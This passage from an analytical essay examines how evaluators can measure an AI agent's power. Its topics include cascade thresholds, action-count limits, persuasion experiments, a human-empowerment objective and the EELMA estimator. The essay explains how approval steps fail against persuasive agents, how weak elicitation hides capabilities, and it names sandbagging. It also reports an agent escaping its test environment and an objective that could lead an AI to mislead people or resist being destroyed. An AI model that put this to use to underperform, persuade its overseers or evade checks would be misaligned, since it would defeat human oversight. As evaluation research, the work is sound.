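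The length of the steady phase grows with the cube root of the network's size, so an evaluator who watched a large network for only a few rounds after the first failure could mistake the start of a collapse for a minor fault. *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that a laboratory experiment with layers of superconducting material that heat each other as they fail confirmed the abrupt transition.

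Studying one network at a time can also give the wrong value of m. Suppose each failure in either of two networks causes, on average, 0.5 further failures in its own network and 0.6 in the other. An engineer who studies only one network calculates an m of 0.5 and expects two failures in total, but m across both networks is 1.1. When these averages differ between the networks, *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) gives the general test, which is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averages exceeds 1.

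Real power grids are usually well below the threshold. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, analysed 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a large North American utility. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the initial outage or outages. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, with 0.13 for cascades without a weather-related outage and 0.55 for cascades with one. The higher figure may overstate how much one outage causes another, because storms also knock out lines independently.

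### Two accidental failures

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but computers that had received it were already crashing. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online.

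Whoever controls such an update can either release it or hold it back. If both outcomes are permanent, these two options give the same scores as control of one lamp, whether the update goes to one computer or to millions.

CrowdStrike had released four updates of the same kind in March and April, and all had worked as expected. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the fault was already in the software but that neither the company's tests nor the earlier updates had set it off.

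The CrowdStrike failure spread mainly because one action reached millions of machines directly. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, traces three major losses of generation within about 20 seconds:

| Time | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 |
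| 12:33:17 | 928 |

Four seconds after the last of these, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that both countries on the peninsula finally lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Their combined loss was about 16 times the three generation losses together and 89 times the first (calculated here). Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

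ENTSO-E describes the blackout as "a local issue that escalated very quickly" and found no single root cause. The blackout therefore shows how far a system can amplify a small disturbance, but not that one action would have been enough to cause it. It was also the first of its kind in Europe, so an evaluator working from a list of past European blackouts would not have found one like it.

### Limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row

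*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes restricting agents by the number of actions they take without human involvement. It argues that limits on the computing power used in training miss agents whose abilities come mainly from reasoning after training. Measuring an agent's effect on the world requires observing the state of the world, which is impractical in open-ended settings. Actions are easier to monitor because developers choose which ones an agent can take and the agent can count them.

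In its simplest form, the rule permits sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, a person has to get involved. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, and agents that work together would share a limit. Osogami acknowledges that a sequence's length is not a direct proxy for its risk, but argues that longer sequences generally allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones.

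Limiting the number of steps also limits an agent's empowerment. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible sequences of three actions, so its empowerment over three steps is at most about 10 bits, and the maximum is lower for fewer steps. But a trigger action takes only one step, and the process it starts doesn't increase the number of possible sequences.

Osogami would require developers to leave out inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and assumes that no single remaining action causes a catastrophe from a normal state. Most of the protection against trigger actions therefore comes from the choice of permitted actions rather than the limit on length.

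An action may be a trigger only in some conditions, so evidence that it is safe has to cover rare conditions too. For example, releasing an update was harmless four times and crashed millions of computers the fifth time. Even if conditions never changed, a tester would need about three million uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a million per use (calculated here).

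The step from T−1 actions to T is also less safe than it looks. Suppose a network's m starts at 0.5, and each action weakens the network slightly, raising m by 0.1. The table shows the average cascade size if a component then fails by chance (calculated here).

| Actions taken | m | Average total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
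| 5 | 1.0 | no limit |

A regulator who had tested every sequence of four actions might reasonably permit a fifth. Osogami's argument assumes that risk can't change abruptly between similar sequences, but it can near a threshold. The argument also assumes that the first T−1 actions leave the world in a safe state. Checking this would require observing the state, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

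A short limit can still help if developers have excluded every trigger action, because it makes it harder for an agent to combine harmless actions into a harmful plan. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline within a broader framework and is concerned with human extinction, not blackouts. But the rule justifies treating short sequences as low-risk only if developers know which single actions are safe, and they can't learn that by counting actions.

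### Measuring how much each action changes

An evaluator can add a measure of how much of the world an action changes. One way is to set goals for each part of the world instead of for each complete state. For a million homes that currently have power, the evaluator could set two goals per home, one that it has power and one that it doesn't. An agent that can't affect any home attains half of these goals and scores 0.5. An agent with a single switch for all the homes can attain any of the goals and scores 1. If the switch covers only a fraction q of the homes, the score is 0.5 + q/2 (calculated here).

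This score rises with the reach of a trigger action, but the evaluator has to choose which parts to count. If each Windows machine had equal weight, an agent that could crash the 8.5 million machines affected in 2024 would score less than 0.505. Counting cancelled operations or stranded passengers might give a very different score, but the evaluator would need a model of everything that depends on those machines.

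Measuring the change after a real action is even harder. The evaluator has to know what would have happened without the action, and the utility that Dobson and colleagues studied had more than one cascade a day from other causes. The average change is also a poor summary when most cascades stop quickly and a few are enormous. It is better to report the chance that a cascade exceeds particular sizes, although estimating this for the largest sizes may require more data than anyone has.

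### Listing irreversible actions

Given a complete model of the environment, a computer can identify every action after which no policy leads back to the earlier state. The evaluator can then examine those actions individually or require a person to approve them.

The list will include many harmless actions. Entering any of the three warehouse bays is irreversible because their doors lock permanently, even if the bay contains only boxes. Outside a simple model, almost every action leaves some permanent trace, such as a used sheet of paper or a message that someone has read, so the evaluator has to decide which traces matter.

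Dangerous actions may also look reversible. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. A useful list would record how long it takes to undo an action's effects, who has to do the work, and what remains lost afterwards. These depend on circumstances at the time, so an action may belong on the list only under some conditions.

### Estimating the fragility of connected systems

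To judge what a small action could set off, the evaluator needs to know how close the connected systems are to a threshold. Small errors in this estimate matter most near the threshold. If m is 0.98, the average cascade has 50 failures, and if m is 0.99, it has 100. An estimate of 0.98 based on 1,000 past failures would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.92 to 1.04, again assuming a Poisson distribution, so the average cascade could be anything from about 12 failures to an unlimited number (calculated here).

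Collecting more data helps only if the system doesn't change in the meantime. Dobson and colleagues point out that the grid they studied changed over the 14 years, and that their results describe risk averaged over the whole period. We can't tell from an average of 0.28 what m was when the grid was most at risk.

An evaluator also needs to look beyond the equipment an agent touches directly. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found that in over half of cases, the next outages in a cascade were on lines that didn't neighbour the previous ones. The evaluator may need information from several operators, who have good security reasons not to share it widely. People's reactions to a failure can also spread or contain it, so a model of the equipment alone is incomplete.

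Where nobody can estimate fragility well, it may be easier to limit how far one action can reach. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing updates of this kind in stages, with checks before each wider release. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the machines it reached, and the checks had caught the fault, it would have affected about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million (calculated here). A staged release works when someone controls each stage and has time to stop it. In Spain and Portugal, operators had only seconds to respond to the cascade, and ENTSO-E reports that the automatic defences activated but could not stop the blackout.

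## Checking for influence over people

Staged releases and approval steps rely on a person to stop the agent before it does damage, so they help only if the agent can't persuade that person to let it proceed. An agent that produces only text may have few actions in the model but be able to do many more things by influencing its readers. The score reflects those extra options only if the modeller includes how readers respond to the text.

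### Recommending one of 64 courses

Suppose all an agent can do is recommend one of 64 courses of action to a person. The person follows the recommendation with probability q and otherwise does the same 65th thing, whatever the agent recommended. The agent then sees what the person did. If the person followed the recommendation, the observation identifies the recommendation exactly, which gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. If the person did the 65th thing, the observation gives no information about the recommendation. Empowerment is therefore 6q bits.

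The table adds POWER, assuming that all 65 outcomes are permanent and have uniform rewards (calculated here).

| What the evaluator assumes about the person | q | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Follows three recommendations in ten | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Follows every recommendation | 1 | 6 | 0.98 |

The agent and its 64 messages are the same in every row. The evaluator can raise the score from that of an inert agent to nearly the maximum by changing an assumption about someone else.

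A modeller can easily set q to 0 without noticing. They might use past records to write that an operator opens a certain valve on one day in a thousand, and treat the operator as part of the environment. In that model, the operator is equally likely to open the valve whatever the agent writes, so the score leaves out persuasion. The mistake resembles merging a hundred different buttons into one action called "press a button". Estimates from recorded behaviour can have the same gap, because the effective empowerment that Song and colleagues define counts influence on beliefs only if the recorded states include those beliefs.

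A single value of q may also be too crude. Suppose the person follows each of 63 harmless recommendations three times in ten, and the 64th is to open the valve that floods the town. The attainable value of the flood is 0.3 if the person would open the valve three times in ten, and 0 if the person never would. The agent's empowerment differs by only 0.007 bits between the two cases (calculated here).

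The number of readers matters too. If a thousand people have access to such a valve, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing what the agent asks, at least one of them will almost certainly do it, whereas a model with one typical reader would give a chance of 1%.

### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers discussed this problem long before chatbots were widely used. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines what it calls Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper covers an oracle's potential for social engineering, which means manipulating people into actions such as handing over access.

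An oracle would score as having no power in a model where people ignore its answers. But people build oracles to use their answers, and those who ask for advice usually intend to act on some of it. The oracle therefore has at least partial influence over whatever they can do.

Developers could restrict the oracle to a fixed list of 64 answers, which would limit its empowerment to 6 bits per question. That would make it harder for the oracle to argue with people at length, but it wouldn't help if one of those answers was enough to get someone to open the valve.

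### A slow human beside a fast AI

Harris and simonsdsuo had to decide how people behave when they put a human agent and an AI agent in the same maze. The Gladstone model assumes that an AI learns so much faster than a person that the person seems to stand still. The calculation has three steps:

1. The human agent learns the best policy for each of many goals while the AI agent moves at random.
2. The researchers freeze the human agent's policies.
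3. The AI agent learns the best response to those frozen policies for each of its own goals.

The human agent's POWER is then the average value its old policies achieve in a world that now contains the trained AI agent. The AI agent's POWER is the average value of its best responses.

In one experiment, two agents on a nine-cell grid could occupy the same cell, so neither could block the other. When their goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER still tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. This conflict disappeared only when the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2, although that figure depends heavily on the method used to mix identical and unrelated goals.

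The human agent in this model responds to the AI agent, because its policy depends on both agents' positions. In the nine-cell experiments, the AI agent could exploit those fixed responses almost perfectly. That probably exaggerates its influence, since a real person might notice the pattern and respond differently. But the model has no messages, and the AI agent can't give the human agent a new goal or a false belief. An evaluator who used this model to score a chatbot would leave out the main way a chatbot affects the world.

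The researchers say that their model offers little insight into agents with imperfect information. They also consider it useful for describing the extreme case, in which an AI learns vastly faster than people, but not the period before that.

### How persuasive current systems are

The most direct way to replace an assumed q is to measure what people do after talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

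The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table compares the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

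The debaters picked the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

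The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters and tied with them when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Its replies went from 294 words in under a second to about 55 words after a 92-second delay, close to the debaters' average of 54 words in 95 seconds. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

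In a power score, q therefore depends partly on how much the agent may write and how quickly, as well as on the reader, so a measurement made under one limit may not hold under another. Slowing the agent down is a real safeguard, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

### Effects that fade and opinions that don't lead to action

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy positions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up.

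Small effects on individuals produce tiny power scores. Suppose a person is equally likely to say yes or no, and an AI can raise the probability of either answer by 12.9 percentage points. Its empowerment over the person's answer is about 0.05 bits. If it can raise the probability by only 1.9 points, its empowerment is about 0.001 bits (both figures calculated here). But if an AI shifted every voter 1.9 points towards yes, a proposal heading for a 51–49 defeat in a referendum would pass. This assumes that each one-point rise in agreement adds one point to the yes vote, which the experiments didn't test.

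An AI's effects on people's attitudes may not predict its effects on their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the two can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions do less to get people to take political action.

The fourth experiment therefore measured an action. After a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' was detectable.

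Whether the influence fades matters a great deal if a harm depends on people staying convinced, as in a long political campaign. It matters much less if the harm takes a single act. If a person opens the valve ten minutes after a conversation, the town floods whether or not they change their mind by the evening.

These figures are also unreliable estimates of q for a working agent. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most they could give away was £1. People may be much harder to persuade when the stakes are high. On the other hand, the AI had to change the minds of people who hadn't asked for its opinion. A programmer who asks an agent which command will fix a server may paste in its answer nearly every time without being persuaded of anything. Repeated conversations could also have larger effects than a single one, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a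 question for future research.

An evaluator without a good estimate of q could set it to 1, as with any other option that the agent may or may not have. An assistant for the valve's operator would then get the highest possible score for its power to flood the town. Setting q to 1 is too pessimistic for most people who read the agent's output, but it shows which of them matter. If a second person must independently check the reason before the operator can open the valve, the evaluator can add that check to the model instead of arguing about how gullible the operator is.

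### Measuring people's power instead

Another approach is to measure how much people can still do when the agent is present. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose such a measure as an AI system's objective. Their 2026 revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives most of the objective's form from axioms.

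The measure starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each one, it takes the probability that a person with that goal would attain it, reduced for delay. This attainable value comes from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, and not from perfect play. One person's power is then

power = log₂ (a₁^ζ + a₂^ζ + a₃^ζ + …)

where each a is an attainable value. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals that the person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, the same as one goal that the person is certain to attain. The AI doesn't have to know or guess which goal the person has.

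To combine several people's power, the measure takes 2^(−ξ × power) for each person, adds up the results, and takes minus the logarithm of the sum. This gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. *A Fair Objective* proves that no gain to k others who have 1 bit each can offset one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 3, for example, no gain to seven such people can offset that loss. Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, and both favour steady power over gambles.

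Heitzig and Potham also prove several results about an AI that usually, but not always, picks the action that scores best on this measure. Such an AI would avoid offering a person too many options, whereas one that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many as it could. If the person picks the option that suits their goal 20 times as often as any other single option, then with ζ = 2 the best menu has 19 options and gives them 2.4 bits, while a menu of 64 gives them only 1.9 (calculated here).

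The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, asking once raises the attainable value of what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time adds nothing (calculated here from the paper's formula).

In most of the cases that *A Fair Objective* covers, the AI would leave its pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. The score for people's power can therefore be high even when people can't get rid of the AI.

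The experimental evidence is still limited. In a small grid world, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase the power of one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot was not told where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. They call for independent attempts to break the method and tests with real people.

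### The same choices in a different place

Measuring people's power can help an evaluator distinguish between agents with the same power score. An agent that controlled one lamp got the same score as an agent that controlled a switch for a million homes. If the list of goals includes things that people need electricity for, the second agent can lower the power of everyone affected by causing a blackout.

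But the evaluator must also predict what the agent will do, because each value a person can attain depends on the AI's policy as well as their own. If the evaluator expects the agent never to touch the switch, people's calculated power stays high. POWER and empowerment avoid this problem by ignoring what the agent is inclined to do. An evaluator could similarly calculate how much power people would keep if the agent took the option that reduced it most, but the result would then depend on whether the model includes that option.

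This check also depends on the assumption about persuasion. Suppose a person can choose any of 64 goals and be certain to attain it, which gives them 6 bits of power. An agent keeps recommending the same goal, and the person gives in with probability q, whatever they wanted before. With ζ = 2, their power falls to 5.0 bits if q is 0.3 and to 0 if q is 1 (calculated here). If the behaviour model ignores messages, the calculated power stays at 6 bits however persuasive the agent is. *A Fair Objective* allows people's behaviour to depend on the AI's past actions, but someone has to write that dependence into the model.

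Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and that an AI relying on them would engage in "wishful thinking". The choice of goals and the model's level of detail could cause similar errors.

Even a correct model could reward deception. The AI might mislead people about how others will behave if this helps everyone attain more of their goals, for example by making each person think that the rest will cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI's model predicts. The evaluator would then need a way to find out what people believe, which no other part of the measure provides.

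## Estimating the score from an agent's behaviour

Every score so far came from a written world model. Nobody can write a complete one for a language model agent, an AI system in which a language model reads text about its surroundings and replies with actions such as clicking a link. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the score from recordings of what the agent does, and a low estimate is reassuring only if the agent performed as well as it could.

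Song and colleagues developed EELMA, the first such method for agents that work in text. An early project page, *EELMA* (2025), describes it as "quantifying POWER of LM agents", but it estimates effective empowerment, the information that the agent's actual choices carry about later states. Effective empowerment is a different measure from POWER and can be low for different reasons.

### From recordings to a number

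The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent many times. For each step, record the text the agent saw, the action it took, and the text it saw a random number of steps later. A discount rate controls how far ahead that usually is.
2. Turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one state.
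3. Train a network to pick out the text that really came later from among texts taken from other runs. It learns to do this both with and without knowing the agent's action.
4. For each recorded step, subtract the network's score without the action from its score with the action, and average the differences.

Researchers call the third step contrastive learning. Each score approximates the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the later text given the information available to the network, divided by that text's overall frequency in the recordings.

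Suppose a page of customer orders makes up 1% of all the later texts. The agent reaches it half the time from its current page, because it clicks two links equally often and only one leads there. Given only the current page, the score for the orders page is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. Given the click that leads there as well, the score is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the information in an even choice between two links (calculated here).

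The 1% cancels in the subtraction, so if the network has learned perfectly, the result is

effective empowerment = the average of log₂ [ P(later text | current text, action) / P(later text | current text) ]

### What the agent chose and what it could have chosen

The term "effective empowerment" comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains a simulated assistant to increase a person's influence over their surroundings. It measures influence under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow, partly because its method has recordings only of those policies.

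That choice matters a great deal for a safety test, because an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has an effective empowerment of 0. Its action carries no information, and McAllester and Stratos (2018) note in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the mutual information between two things can't exceed the information in either one alone.

The warehouse robot at the junction has an empowerment of 1.58 bits. But if it enters bay C every time, its effective empowerment is 0, even if bay C holds the flood valve. If it enters bay C 98% of the time and each of the other two bays 1% of the time, its effective empowerment is 0.16 bits (calculated here). A low estimate can therefore come from an agent that has few options or from one that almost always chooses the same option.

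In a summary for general readers, Song and colleagues compare their measure to assessing an athlete's versatility instead of their performance in a single sport. An Olympic archer who did only archery would do badly on such a test but could still be dangerous.

Song and colleagues vary the agent's behaviour by giving it many different goals. The estimator isn't given the goals, but they shape the runs it is trained on. If an evaluator records an agent only while it files invoices, the score describes only that behaviour. But with another prompt, the same agent might be able to redirect the company's payments.

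In small games, the researchers could also calculate the maximum possible empowerment. As they added boxes to a grid or disks to a puzzle, the agents used less of the influence available to them, so their effective empowerment fell further below the maximum. Their rewards fell too. On a real website nobody can calculate the maximum, so an evaluator can't tell how far below it a low estimate is.

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects effective empowerment to success at a range of goals:

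√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β describes how consistently the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that the horizon is long, goals are spread evenly over all states, and every state is reachable. Song and colleagues adapt it to language model agents and use it to motivate their measure. But the theorem sets only a minimum for the average reward, so high effective empowerment implies that the agent does at least fairly well, while an effective empowerment of 0 is compatible with any level of success.

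### Errors in the estimate

The subtraction gives the right answer only if the leftover errors in the two scores cancel on average. Song and colleagues say this would happen with perfect training and an unlimited number of comparison texts, but they trained on batches of 256 examples, so some bias may remain.

A constant bias did no harm in the work on assistance, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. But it matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a score is below a threshold.

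The estimate can be too high or too low. Each of the two training objectives gives a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos make the same point about subtracting upper bounds.

Some published estimates are clearly too low. True effective empowerment can't be negative, but when an agent typed invalid login details, the average estimate was −0.094 bits. The error is therefore at least 0.094 bits, which is large compared with the low scores an evaluator might rely on. Retraining the estimator on the same recordings also changes the estimate. For one model on one website, three training runs gave 0.37, 0.43 and 0.47 bits.

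Recordings can also miss rare actions. If an agent takes some action in one run out of 800, there is a 37% chance that 800 independent runs won't include it (calculated here). Missing it would barely change the average, but the missed action could be a trigger action.

### How well the estimates match other measurements

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two small games. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly computed values.

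The researchers computed those direct values by counting how often each action led to each later state in the recorded runs. The comparison therefore shows that EELMA can recover the influence in the recordings, but it doesn't test whether the recordings include everything the agent could do.

A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that the scores are at the right level. In one comparison, EELMA's average for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.223 bits, while the direct value was 0.295 bits. When a small language model reworded the descriptions of the puzzle, EELMA's average dropped to 0.025 bits, although the agent's moves were the same. Rewording made little difference in the grid game. The paper also reports small errors for individual Tower of Hanoi states after rewording, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop unless the two results weight the states differently.

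The researchers then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward in three of the four domains. It had no clear relationship with reward in the fourth, an online shop, possibly because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

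These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is. Even 0.39 is low enough that an agent's score on one website is a poor predictor of how it would compare on another.

The reward in these tests also shrinks with every step an agent takes, so slow successes count for less. The table compares two of the models.

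| Domain | Tasks solved, GPT-4o | Tasks solved, o3 | Bits, GPT-4o | Bits, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Online shop | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 | 0.38 |

o3 solved more tasks in three of the four domains but had the lower empowerment score in all four. The differences in tasks solved are small enough to be chance. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the scores would have thought o3 clearly less capable, when overall it solved 99 tasks and GPT-4o solved 92. If the worry is whether an agent can complete a harmful task at all, taking a few more steps is not much of a safeguard.

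All of these models are now old. The game experiments used models from the same period, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. None of the three OpenAI models in the web tests solved more than about 17% of the tasks in any domain. The relationship between empowerment and success might differ for a model that solves most of the tasks, particularly if it succeeds by making the same good choice every time.

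### Changing the score without changing the model

Song and colleagues found that an agent's score can change a lot while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents see their previous three steps raised it from about 0.3 to about 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

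Memory made an even bigger difference in a test that comes closer to a real safety concern. The researchers stopped logging the agent in to the shop administration site automatically, so it had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o logged itself in on 137 of 182 runs with one step of memory, and on none of 20 runs without memory. GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 runs, even with one step of memory.

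Twenty failures don't prove that GPT-4o can't log in without memory, since a true success rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible (calculated here). But someone who had tested only the version without memory would never have recorded the agent gaining administrator access, and might have concluded that it couldn't.

In the same case, the agent's estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details, well above the figure for invalid ones. Nobody had programmed the estimator to treat logging in as important, so a similar method might help people notice when an agent gains access to something, but only in runs where the agent does gain that access.

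Calling this power-seeking would be an exaggeration. The agent needed to log in to do its task, and the instructions that Song and colleagues published for their web agents include the address of the page with the passwords.

Newer models' scores also depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to a test. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the same model scored 38.3%.

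OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a large gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, one that works the same way for every company's models and one that uses OpenAI's tools for managing memory. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the common harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's tools. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

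ARC Prize keeps the common harness to compare models fairly. A safety evaluator aims instead to find out the most an agent can do. These are puzzle scores, not estimates of empowerment, but Song and colleagues found that reasoning and memory raised empowerment and reward together. So settings that triple a puzzle score could plausibly change an empowerment estimate too.

These results were low because the testers hadn't done enough elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. None of the results required the model to underperform deliberately, but a model might do so, and that calls for different checks.

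### High scores without useful control

The score can also go up for reasons unrelated to success at the task. In the Reddit domain, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, on 43 of 106 runs (about 40%). This gave the model more varied later states and a fairly high score, although it did poorly on the tasks.

Song and colleagues treat this as artificial inflation because the outside sites were unrelated to the tasks. For a safety evaluator, it may be the most important result in the recordings. An agent that was supposed to stay inside a test environment reached the open internet, so a higher score is reasonable, even if the agent was only confused about which site to use.

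Errors can raise the score with less justification. In another test, three sizes of Qwen2.5 acted as customer service agents. On airline tasks, the score rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the score fell as model size increased. Smaller models made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. Their actions did affect what they saw next, so the estimator counted that effect towards their scores.

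The retail result is a reason to be cautious about low scores too. The largest model scored lowest partly because it made fewer kinds of mistake, so an evaluator who used the ranking to decide which model needed the least supervision would have chosen the most capable one.

Song and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They note that more options aren't always better, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, and that their measure leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. They recommend using the measure alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

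### What to ask for after a low estimate

A low estimate means that, in the recorded runs, the agent's choice of action had little measurable effect on the text it saw later. The table lists possible reasons and a way to check each one.

| Possible reason | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The setup held the agent back | New runs with step-by-step reasoning, more memory, the tools it will have in use, and the developer's recommended settings |
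| The agent kept making the same choice | New runs with a wide range of goals, including some that require gaining access or control |
| The recordings missed rare actions | More runs, and a list of every type of action that appears only once or twice |
| The estimator is biased | Several retrainings on the same recordings, and a test on data where the right answer is zero |
| The embeddings lost important differences | The same recordings with the text reworded, and with a different embedding model |
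| The agent has changed | A new estimate after every change to the model, its prompt or its tools |

The evaluator can create data where the correct score is zero by randomly swapping the recorded actions between runs that were in the same situation. The actions then carry no information about what came later, so any nonzero estimate is the estimator's error. Swapping is easy in a small game, but two runs on a website may never be in exactly the same situation.

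When the results differ between setups, the evaluator should report the highest as well as the average. If an agent scored 0.01 bits without step-by-step reasoning and 0.19 with it, the average of 0.10 describes neither version. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be a little too high, but overestimating is the safer error here.

The evaluator should also ask the agent to do the specific action people are worried about, under the best setup available, and count how often it succeeds. For an agent that might gain administrator access, that means telling it to log in. Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment wouldn't replace this test, because an agent that logs in whenever it can may have an effective empowerment of zero.

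## Checking for deliberate underperformance

Telling an agent to log in and counting its successes measures its ability only if the agent tries to succeed. An agent that can log in might fail on purpose. AI researchers call this sandbagging, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) define in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* as a model concealing its true capabilities.

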